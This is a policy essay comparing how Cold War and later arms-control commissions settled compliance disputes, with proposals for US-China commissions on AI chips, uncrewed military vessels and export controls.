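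The INF commission was the exception because it had no fixed calendar. Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) quotes its governing clause, which obliged the parties to meet only if one of them requested it. The treaty was already in serious trouble when the commission met in November 2016, its first meeting since 2003 according to Tabirian (2016), in *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*.

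### START's urgent procedure

START had the most exact timetable. Under the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, signed in Moscow in July 1991, a party with an urgent concern about compliance could demand a special session. Its request had to describe the concern, name the head of its delegation and propose a date and place. The party could also propose a way to resolve the concern, such as a "visit with special right of access" to the place where it believed the suspect activity had happened.

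The other party had seven days to answer. It could accept the proposed date or name another up to ten days later. It could also accept the visit, suggest different terms for it or offer another method. If both sides agreed on a method, they could skip the session. The session could last no more than 30 days.

Suppose that A and B have copied these rules, and that A proposes to meet on day 14.

| Deadline | Rule | The 400 chips |
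|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A sends its request. | A writes that 400 chips may have left the declared site, and asks to count the chips there. |
| Day 7 | B must answer. | B offers a later date and does not mention the count. |
| Day 24 | The session must open, ten days after the proposed date at the latest. | The delegations compare shipping records with the company's inventory. |
| Day 54 | The session must end, 30 days after opening at the latest. | They sign a record of what they agree on, or go home without one. |

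Either side could also ask for more information, which the other had to supply within seven days without delaying the session. An ordinary START session was slower because the other side had 14 days to answer, the opening could slip 30 days beyond the proposed date, and the protocol set no maximum length. With the same proposal, A might have waited until day 44 for the session to open.

The timetable requires B to talk but not to agree. B's delegation could arrive on day 24, deny everything for 30 days and leave. The visit also required B's consent, so A had no right to enter the site on suspicion alone.

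Another drawback is that the procedure warns the suspect. If B agreed on day 7 to a visit on day 14, the company would have two weeks from A's request to retrieve the chips from the laboratory. If it did, A's inspectors would find all 10,000 in their racks. A would lose its proof, but the chips would be back in place, and A might reasonably accept that. Several of the American–Soviet disputes ended in much the same way.

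### Why the talks were private

Under the rules of the Standing Consultative Commission, its proceedings were private and neither side could publish them unless both commissioners agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate committee in 1979 that this had made the exchanges fairly candid. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, said that privacy let the delegations discuss an ambiguous activity without outsiders immediately announcing a violation and concluding that the agreements were falling apart.

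Privacy also helped to protect intelligence. A senior intelligence officer sat with the delegation to advise on what it could say. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising an issue and defending its position. But he warned that the Soviets might use the commission to learn how well American surveillance worked. A would face the same risk when B asked why A suspected one site rather than another.

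The disadvantage is that the public cannot tell whether a private body is working. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 1986 whether Washington had raised a suspect Soviet radar in the commission, the British minister replied that its proceedings were confidential. According to Hansard (1986), she added that the Americans had raised it with Moscow "on various occasions" without getting a satisfactory answer, but she did not say where. US officials partly addressed this problem by briefing six congressional committees. Graybeal also told senators that the negotiating record left each government free to publish if it decided this was in its interest.

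Leaks caused trouble anyway. Before a special session in early 1975, American newspapers and magazines ran articles about supposed Soviet violations, and the Soviet delegation complained. It complained again in March 1978, after the US government published a paper on compliance.

START's drafters improved on the older rule by making the commission's written agreements public unless it decided otherwise, though its discussions were confidential. New START kept this arrangement and added rules on data. Each party could publish the total numbers of deployed missiles, bombers and warheads, but not the other's site diagrams or the serial numbers of individual missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. A chip agreement could copy this quite closely. The governments might publish the number of chips at declared sites and any new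 rule that companies must follow, while keeping addresses, customers and accusations private.

### Early questions under SALT

In July 1979 the State Department published a list of the questions that each side had raised, which the Senate committee reprinted with the testimony. These five show the range:

| Raised by | Question | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In 1973 it saw new silos at Soviet missile sites, which might have held extra missiles. | The Soviets said they were launch-control posts. US intelligence came to agree, and Washington closed the matter in 1977. |
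| United States | In 1973 and 1974 the radar of an air-defence system, the SA-5, seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, which might have been a test for missile defence. | The Soviets denied testing it for that purpose. The activity stopped a short time later. |
| United States | In early 1976 the Soviets were late in dismantling old launchers. | They admitted that 41 were unfinished, completed them by 1 June and held back new missile submarines from sea trials until then. |
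| Soviet Union | From 1973 American crews put shelters of about 2,700 square feet over missile silos, which might have hidden work from satellites. | Washington said they kept out the weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977 and gave them up in 1979. |
| Soviet Union | The Americans seemed to have dismantled a missile-defence site in Montana without following one detail of the agreed procedure. | They showed the Soviets photographs from before and after, which apparently settled it. |

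In the radar and shelter cases, the accused government changed what it was doing while insisting that it had done nothing wrong. That was easier in private, where neither government had to be seen giving way. The Soviets did the same with a large net they had stretched over a test silo, arguing that the agreement did not cover it and then removing it.

The commission was less useful when the agreement's text was unclear. The Interim Agreement barred the Soviets from turning launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the two sides had not agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of negotiations the American delegation announced its own definition, and the Soviets made clear they did not accept it. They later deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced. Washington objected in 1975 but had to concede that the SS-19 broke no rule. The delegations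 could not settle the definition in the commission, so the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, wrote one based on weight.

Graybeal concluded that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the letter mattered to Moscow. Beijing's complaint about the November 2026 chip rule also relies on an understanding that the other side never signed.

The 1979 record comes from one government, which was then asking the Senate to approve SALT II and wanted the commission to look effective. Still, the changes to shelters and launchers were physical, and the other side could check them by satellite. The more serious criticism is that the commission suited only small matters. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said the real problem was violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar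 Site* reported considerable support in the Reagan administration for scrapping the commission.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The violation Perle had in mind was a radar that American intelligence detected in July 1983, under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide interceptors over its own territory. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart that the radar broke the treaty and asked him to halt construction until they had resolved the dispute. The Soviet commissioner refused and called the charge "groundless", according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* in The Washington Times, a newspaper that had obtained a secret report.

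Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It also accused Washington of breaking the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Podvig and Woolf (2019) think this countercharge had some technical merit. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear violation, but its military value was doubtful. Podvig and Woolf consider it unsuitable for guiding interceptors and say that the Soviets had apparently chosen the site for convenience.

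In 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating. The accusation helped it defend its Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme that would itself have conflicted with the ABM Treaty. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that such public charges made it harder for the commission to hold a useful dialogue during Reagan's first term.

Moscow weakened its case in 1987 by letting three members of Congress visit the site. They largely agreed that the radar could not direct a missile defence, but they saw that it was in the wrong place and doubted that it would be much use for watching space. Soviet representatives eventually had to concede the last point in the commission.

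In July 1988 Moscow offered to comply by dismantling the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. It made more offers at a review of the treaty in Geneva that August. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review reproduces White House messages about private lunches between William Burns, who led the American delegation, and Viktor Karpov of the Soviet foreign ministry. Karpov had been deputy Soviet commissioner in 1976, so he knew the subject well.

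On 24 August Karpov admitted that the radar was in the wrong location. He suggested fitting baffles to restrict its beam and letting American inspectors confirm the change, and hinted that Moscow might have to destroy the radar. A few days later he asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviets acted. On 30 August he said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed demolition, and suggested that the two countries could run the radar together to track objects in deep space.

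Burns rejected everything short of demolition. A radar of this size takes years to build, so the ban was meant to give each side years of warning before the other could have a nationwide defence. A modified radar could be converted back much faster than a new one could be built. The review ended on 31 August without a joint statement. Some American officials wanted to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to justify suspending or leaving a treaty. But the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that Reagan had only told the Pentagon to study the option.

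In October Moscow handed the radar to the Soviet Academy of Sciences to become a space research centre, still without admitting a violation. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, in a letter to President George H. W. Bush. Gorbachev wanted START, and by then American officials had reportedly told Moscow that the Senate would be unlikely to approve it while the radar stood.

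The dispute lasted six years and ended in a letter between presidents, outside the commission. Podvig and Woolf still think the commission was useful, because both governments came to understand the exact complaint and the evidence became hard to deny. Graybeal had advised in 1979 against tying one compliance question to another. Washington followed that advice when it refused to trade Krasnoyarsk for its own radars in Greenland and Britain, but Moscow finally changed its position because the issue was linked to a treaty it wanted.

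### The red box

Nearly two decades later, Washington let a potentially more important Russian move pass. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and it required a new type to differ substantially from old ones so that neither side could evade the rule by renaming a missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

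Podvig and Woolf say that this would normally have counted as a violation, and that it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have fielded. Instead, the two delegations used the START commission to find a way around the rule. Inspectors needed a visible difference between the missiles and there was none, so the parties agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the front of its container.

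The United States never treated the RS-24 as a compliance problem. START was due to expire in December 2009, and its successor openly listed the RS-24 as an existing type, counted its warheads and required Russia to show it to American inspectors. The compromise therefore kept the missile within the treaty system, although it relied on the pretence that a painted box made the missile new.

### The 9M729 missile

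The INF Treaty collapsed over its main dispute. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles with the same ranges on ships and aircraft. A country could also test a sea-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, as long as it did not later put the same missile on a truck.

American officials believed that Russia had done just that, first testing a missile to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher and then testing the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile one. Russia apparently replied that the two missiles were different. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so American officials had to rely on intelligence. Podvig and Woolf write that the United States seems to have had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. Washington shared this evidence with some NATO allies but never with Russia or the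 public, so outsiders cannot check that judgement.

It was also slow to say what it was accusing Russia of:

- In 2013 it raised its concern in diplomatic meetings, and in 2014 it made a public accusation.
- In November 2016, at Washington's request, the treaty's commission held a two-day session in Geneva, its thirtieth. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine attended as well, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016).
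- In late 2017 American officials publicly identified the missile as the 9M729.
- In November 2018 they explained in public how they thought Russia had broken the rule.

Moscow had almost certainly worked out which missile the Americans meant, but because the accusation was vague, it could say that it had nothing specific to answer. Moscow also had complaints of its own. The most serious was that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could also fire cruise missiles, and Washington failed to reassure it.

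The Obama administration apparently also wanted Russia to admit the violation before the two sides discussed a remedy. Under SALT, by contrast, governments had sometimes changed what they were doing without admitting a breach. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that the commission arrange for Russia to show the missile to American experts, who could measure its fuel tank and estimate its range. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container near Moscow, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a static exhibit could not establish the missile's range. The following month the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

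A could avoid the worst of this by naming the site and the approximate number of chips in its first message, without having to say how it knew.

### New START

New START had nearly everything the INF Treaty lacked by then, including inspections, constant data exchanges and a commission that had to meet twice a year. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine and coming under Western sanctions, Russia barred American inspectors, saying that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States.

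The commission was meant to handle practical questions like this one, which concerned visas and flights. The two governments scheduled a session in Cairo for the end of November 2022, but Russia called it off the day before. In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing both the inspections and the session. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, although Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers.

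New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The parties used it in 2021, so the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and the commission lost its legal basis. The rule requiring regular meetings unless both sides agreed otherwise had been useful because it made Russia's refusal to meet an easily verified breach, but proving the breach did not bring the Russian delegation back.

### How much depends on political will

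Podvig and Woolf conclude that the deciding factor is how committed the two governments are to arms control as a way of dealing with their security problems. They argue that good forums and clear texts can widen leaders' choices but cannot replace that commitment.

The contrast between Krasnoyarsk and the red box strongly supports their view. Washington spent six years contesting a radar of little military use, and then helped to legalise a missile that could carry hundreds more warheads. The technical seriousness of the two cases cannot explain the difference. New START also supports their view, because it had the best procedures of any of these treaties when Moscow stopped using them.

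But the argument is hard to test, because after any settlement one can easily say that the will to settle must have existed. Podvig and Woolf also chose only three cases, all about Soviet or Russian conduct, and describe them as illustrative. The INF dispute, the one failure among them, involved unwilling leaders, hidden evidence and a vague definition of a cruise missile's range, so one cannot tell from it which of these mattered most.

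The SALT cases allow a fairer comparison, because they involved the same two governments in the same few years. The argument over late dismantling ended within months, because a written procedure specified what counted as a dismantled launcher and when the work was due, and the Soviets could hardly dispute that they were behind. The commission could not settle the argument over the SS-19, because the parties had never defined a heavy missile. Political will was presumably much the same in both disputes, and the outcomes differed because of the agreed text.

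Leaders decide whether to allow a settlement, but clear rules and shared evidence make it easier for them to settle. Asking what each side stands to lose may be more useful than asking how willing it is to settle. In 1989 Gorbachev stood to lose START, but by 2022 Putin apparently valued New START less than the chance to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine.

By that measure, Washington and Beijing have some reason to settle. Each depends on the truce for goods its industry needs, such as rare earths for American factories. But the truce runs for only a few weeks at a time, so neither government has much reason to protect a commission attached to it.

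### What would carry over to chips and AI

The arms-control commissions interpreted treaties, but the United States and China have no treaty limiting chips or AI models. Their trade board excludes high technology, and their AI dialogue, as publicly described, has no role in compliance. A new commission would therefore have very little to interpret at first.

The commission could begin by writing procedures, as the SALT commission did. Officials could agree on what counts as a declared site, how a company should record a chip sent away for repair and what a count must include. Neither government would have to accept a limit to do this work, and both would need the procedures if they ever agreed on one. The officials should also sign a single record of each agreement in English and Chinese, with both texts equally valid, as the American and Soviet commissioners did in English and Russian. That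 would avoid the conflicting summaries that have followed every recent summit.

Because companies own most AI chips, B needs a law that requires data centres to admit inspectors and keep records. The SALT rules let each delegation bring any advisers it needed, and an engineer from the chip's manufacturer would be useful to A's delegation. But that engineer might also learn about a competitor's data centre, so the commission would have to bind company experts to secrecy and probably limit what they could see.

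Many of the chips are also in third countries. START's commission faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union broke up and left long-range missiles in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The parties rewrote its rules for five members. A session could go ahead with only two members if one was the United States. A member that missed a session normally had 30 days to object to an agreement made there before its silence counted as consent. Malaysia or Singapore could join a chip commission on similar terms for cases on its own territory. Both would have reason to join, since otherwise Washington and Beijing would discuss their data centres without them.

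Remote observation is much less effective for chips than it was for missiles. Satellites could observe the Krasnoyarsk radar for years during its construction because nobody could move it, whereas a few trucks can carry away 400 chips in a night. A commission for chips would therefore depend more on records and visits, which the accused government controls and could more easily obstruct.

Speed may be the most awkward difference. A dispute that began in December 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and moved at the pace of Krasnoyarsk would be ending now. Even START's urgent procedure is slow for AI. If the military laboratory kept its 400 chips running until day 54, it would get about 518,000 chip-hours while the delegations talked. A and B could shorten the deadlines, for example to three days for an answer and ten for the session, since they would be arguing about an inventory rather than a missile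 design.

The commission's rules would also go out of date quickly. A and B could borrow New START's division between technical and substantive changes. Their commissioners could add each new chip to the list of covered products once it passes an agreed performance threshold. Changing the threshold itself would affect what each side may buy and sell, so the governments should decide that.

They could also require a halt while the talks go on, which General Ellis asked for in 1983 and did not get. From the day A sends its request, the company in B could not move chips or delete logs, and it would have to keep its camera recordings. A few weeks of this would be a very small burden on an innocent company. A guilty one could still bring the 400 chips back, but the recordings would show them arriving.

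## Reviewing dangerous military encounters

The arms-control commissions spent months or years on a single question. A near-collision between two warships lasts a few minutes, and the officers on board can best explain it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union let their navies run a separate procedure for such encounters. The American and Chinese armed forces have a looser procedure. The drafters of both procedures had crewed ships in mind.

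### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other closely. Some crews aimed guns at passing ships, and pilots flew low over the other side's decks. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs holding practical talks away from political attention. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in May 1972, at the Moscow summit that also produced SALT I.

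The agreement regulates how commanders behave but does not limit their ships or weapons. A ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a risk of collision, but the text sets no minimum distance, so much depends on the captain's judgement. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. Ships manoeuvring in sight of each other use standard flag, sound and light signals to show what they are about to do.

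The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the procedures that support these rules. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. It reports incidents through naval attachés, the officers who represent it at embassies, so a complaint can go from one navy to the other without waiting for diplomats. Delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working. The first meeting led to a protocol in May 1973, in which each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships.

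### The 1980 review

The annual review faced a serious test after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. In spring 1980, the US Navy sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April. Two more incidents had occurred by 26 April.

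American officers complained to the Soviet naval attaché. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing. He said the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand new negotiations, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations.

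The Americans went to Moscow as planned but refused the usual lavish entertainment. According to Winkler, the Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The remark was parochial, but it helps explain why the meetings survived. Each delegation could treat the other as fellow professionals with a safety problem, whatever their governments were doing on land.

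In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said the agreement had "worked very well". When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review, "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed its procedures after the Soviets complained about how American pilots approached their bombers. Lehman served in an administration that publicly accused Moscow of cheating on arms treaties, so his praise carries some weight.

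It is still testimony from one side. Neither navy routinely published its incident figures. Eight incidents around one ship in about two weeks show that harassment continued eight years after the agreement. Relations between the two countries also changed for other reasons, so it is hard to know how many collisions the agreement prevented. Other governments evidently thought the agreement useful, because eleven more NATO members signed similar ones with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

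The two navies also had similar interests. Both operated far from home, wanted to use the high seas freely, and had expensive ships that the other could damage. A rule against dangerous manoeuvres therefore protected both about equally.

### American and Chinese forces

The United States and China began with meetings and added rules of conduct only later. In January 1998 their defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. According to UDN, it provides for a working group and an annual meeting led by generals or admirals. The two countries set out the rules in a memorandum in November 2014 and added an annex on encounters between aircraft in 2015. The memorandum draws heavily on existing navigation rules and is not legally binding.

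The most serious obstacle is that the United States and China disagree about the law. American ships and aircraft regularly pass through the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea to assert that these are international waters, and they collect intelligence near China's coast. Beijing considers much of this illegitimate. After a working-group meeting in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese navy said it opposed "close-in reconnaissance" and provocation under the pretext of free navigation, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

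If a Chinese fighter flies within ten metres of an American surveillance aircraft, the Americans will ask how the fighter was flown, while the Chinese will ask why the American aircraft was there. Officers reviewing the encounter can measure the distance, but they cannot settle a disagreement over sovereignty. The American and Soviet navies mostly avoided such disagreements because each accepted the other's right to be on the high seas.

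The two sides have even argued over what to discuss. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not attend a scheduled video meeting. American commanders accused China of failing to honour the agreement, while the Chinese navy said the United States had tried to impose its own agenda.

Beijing has also used the meetings to send political messages. It suspended them in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The US Navy attended in 1980 even though it had a stronger reason to stay away, since its complaint was about the other navy's own conduct.

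The two sides have met regularly since then. In November 2025 they discussed "typical cases of naval and air encounters", according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. The Americans and Soviets held similar discussions. *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (Heraldez, 2025) describes the forum as a place for "discussions between operators", and the American side included officers from the fleet, the air force and the coast guard.

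The latest meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, and delegates agreed on topics for 2027. The talks continued after the American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the second day. However, Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen that same day, and the Chinese navy said the Shanghai talks were meant to carry out the leaders' "important consensus", as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported. If the talks depend on good relations between the leaders, they may stop when those relations worsen.

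There is little evidence that the agreements have changed behaviour. The fatal collision near Hainan Island in 2001 came three years after the first agreement. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. That count comes from one side and covers time before and after Beijing suspended the meetings, so it cannot be used to judge whether the meetings helped. Both armed forces say they review how well the 2014 rules are working, but they do not publish the results.

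### The crisis working group

A separate working group deals with how the two defence ministries should communicate in a crisis. It met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, led by Cynthia Karras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international office. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the group's first meeting, but Global Times calls it the fourth. The Chinese count is probably right, since in October 2020 the Pentagon announced the first meeting of a group with almost the same name. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication. The November meeting was the group's first since that agreement.

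The officials discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, according to UA.News, but the Pentagon did not describe any specific agreement. Beijing has left crisis lines unanswered before, so a useful memorandum would specify who must answer and how soon. The group could also decide how a captain can question the people who control an uncrewed vessel, although the published summaries do not mention such vessels.

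### An agreement for autonomous systems

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) points out that this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement did not apply because it defines aircraft as manned.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worry about machines that make some of their own decisions where rival forces meet. A human captain can understand an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous vessel follows its programming even when the result makes no sense in the circumstances. The vessel could work as its engineers intended and still do something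 its commander would not have ordered.

The central idea is to write rules about what a machine does, because rivals can see its behaviour but not its code. A rule that a vessel must turn away from a warship is therefore much easier to check than a rule about how the vessel's software weighs risks.

The agreement could also require each side to announce when it sends autonomous systems into a disputed area. Even short notice would help a captain who meets an unfamiliar vessel at night. The other side could use military talks or a hotline to ask how the systems are likely to behave. The governments could also declare some areas off-limits to autonomous systems.

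Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking machines to show how autonomous they are, with paint, lights, flags or radio signals. Accurate marking is difficult. A state could mark a vessel falsely, for example to keep a rival away. Many systems also switch between remote control and autonomy, and some operators have misunderstood their own machines. A simple light that shows whether anyone is steering at that moment might be more useful than a five-level scale.

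Rules also fail when obeying them is too dangerous. Before the First World War, warships were supposed to stop merchant ships and look after their crews before sinking them. Submarines had to surface to do this, which made them easy to attack, and the rule collapsed. The CNAS paper therefore recommends rules that each side has its own reasons to follow. A rule against collisions should qualify in peacetime, since both sides would lose a vessel in a collision.

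Another rule should settle who is responsible for an uncrewed vessel's actions. The officer who launched it may have been asleep when it turned, and the programmer may work for a private company. The clearest rule between governments is to hold the deploying state responsible for whatever the vessel does, as it would be for a ship with a captain. That state can then decide whether to discipline an officer or sue a supplier. Without such a rule, states could easily avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

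Researchers have only begun to work out the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the proposed agreement is feasible. At a workshop for the project, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

### Pledges on human control

Washington and Beijing have discussed a related but broader principle. At a 2024 meeting, Biden and Xi reached an understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war, but they added no way to check it.

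The wider pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit is less clear. He used several formulas in one interview, which Reuters reported, and they mean different things:

- Humans should be involved "in any military decisions" that an AI system makes. This would cover a drone boat changing course.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would leave the drone boat free to steer itself.
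- No major operation should begin without a human. An officer could meet this condition by launching a hundred drones in the morning and leaving them alone until evening.

China's account does not confirm any of them. Xi's remark about human control, also quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, was about AI in general. The declaration that China, Russia and the United States issued the same day promises talks on nuclear risks but does not mention AI, according to the text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

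Xi may have said more in private, but it is safest to treat the pledge as Bessent's description of a conversation until Beijing repeats it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

### An uncrewed vessel and a frigate

Suppose State A and State B have agreed on rules for uncrewed vessels. Each vessel must stay at least 1,000 metres from a crewed warship, turn away when the warship sends an agreed radio signal, and show a flashing light when nobody is steering. Warships must not deliberately approach the vessels.

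A's vessel is following B's frigate in international waters. Both are heading north at 15 knots, with A's vessel 4,000 metres to the west. At 10:00 A's vessel turns towards the frigate, and the gap begins to shrink by 5 metres a second.

| Time | Gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 4,000 m | The vessel turns towards the frigate. |
| 10:08 | 1,600 m | The frigate sends the signal to keep clear. |
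| 10:10 | 1,000 m | The vessel crosses the limit. |
| 10:12 | 400 m | The frigate turns sharply away, and the vessel passes behind it. |

The frigate turned 80 seconds before the two would have collided. The frigate's captain reports the encounter, and B's naval attaché complains to A's navy the same day. Officers from both sides then meet to review it.

| Question | Evidence | Would A have to reveal software? |
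|---|---|---|
| Did the vessel come too close? | Position records from both sides | No |
| Did the frigate cause this by approaching? | The same records | No |
| Did the frigate send the signal? | Its radio recording | No |
| Did the vessel receive the signal? | The vessel's radio log | No, but B has to trust the log |
| Was the light flashing? | Video from the frigate | No |
| Was anyone steering? | A's control-room records | No, but they may show how A manages its fleet |
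| Why did the vessel not turn away? | Code and test results | Probably |

The officers can therefore establish a breach without inspecting the software. The vessel had two minutes to respond before it reached the limit, and it kept going. A is accountable for the breach even if nobody in its navy chose it.

A has good reason to withhold the last answer. If it admitted that glare from the sun had blinded the vessel's cameras, B would learn how to hide a ship from every vessel of that type. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) discuss this trade-off in arms control generally, where the openness that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses a rival could exploit in war.

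B does not really need the answer. The Soviet and American navies stopped practices that the other side disliked without having to explain why they had started them. A could say that it has corrected the problem, and B could watch what happens next. Suppose the old software failed in one close encounter out of ten. If A had changed nothing, the chance of 29 encounters in a row without a failure would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. A run of 29 clean encounters would therefore be fairly good evidence of a real change, provided the conditions were similar, since a fault that appears only at sunrise would not show up at noon.

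B might be tempted to create those encounters to learn how the vessel reacts. The rule against deliberate approaches would discourage this, and the position records would show whether a frigate had broken the rule.

An annual meeting is too infrequent for dealing with software faults. If A has 50 vessels running the same program, all 50 may have the same fault, whereas one human captain's mistake is not automatically repeated by the others. A should keep all the vessels farther away, perhaps at 3,000 metres, from the day it receives a credible complaint until it has corrected the fault. The annual review could then consider whether the 1,000-metre limit is still sensible.

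The two sides also need to decide in advance what the frigate may do if it cannot turn in time. A captain may fire more readily at a vessel with nobody on board, and A may accept its loss more easily than the death of a crew. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that in scenario exercises, agreed safety measures sometimes seemed ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed systems might themselves help to maintain stability. But Horowitz and Scharre consider a policy under which autonomous vessels fire only if fired upon. If A had armed its vessel and adopted that policy, a warning shot from the frigate at 10:11 might have started the battle that the captain was trying to avoid. When A gives notice of the deployment, it should therefore say whether the vessel is armed and whether the vessel would treat a warning shot as an attack.

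## Discussing controls and thefts that one side will not negotiate

In disputes over chips and AI models, states often have less common ground than naval officers, who can agree that a vessel came too close without settling who has rights in the surrounding sea. State A may say that its export rules protect its security and are not negotiable, while State B may deny that anyone on its territory stole or diverted anything. The United States and China have faced both problems. In 2015 they reached an agreement on the theft of secrets without either having to admit to stealing any. In 2023 they began talks about export controls, though neither expected the controls to change.

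### The 2023 information exchange

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, agreed in Beijing on 28 August 2023 to launch an "export control enforcement information exchange". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce* describes it as a platform "to reduce misunderstanding of U.S. national security policies". Assistant secretaries, who rank well below the minister, would lead the American side. The two sides held the first meeting at China's commerce ministry the next day, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

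The readout set no schedule for further meetings of the export-control exchange, but a separate working group on commercial issues was to meet twice a year at vice-minister level and include company representatives. The exchange was therefore the more junior of the two and the easier to drop.

China's Commerce Ministry described it differently. The ministry said the two sides would explain their export-control systems to each other, and did not use the word "enforcement". The difference mattered because China had begun requiring licences for gallium and germanium that same month, and under the ministry's description American officials could ask about those licences too.

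Raimondo refused to negotiate over national security, but Republicans criticised her for discussing export controls with China at all. Former Commerce Department officials quoted in Inside U.S. Trade's *Former officials* expected the talks to bring the United States little benefit, though they disagreed about whether it should have started them.

Seven weeks after the first meeting, Washington tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but the ministers kept meeting. In November 2023, Wang complained about the new rules and Raimondo repeated that national security was "not negotiable", Export Compliance Daily reported. Although the exchange had not softened the controls, the ministers also announced technical talks on protecting trade secrets that companies disclose when they apply for licences.

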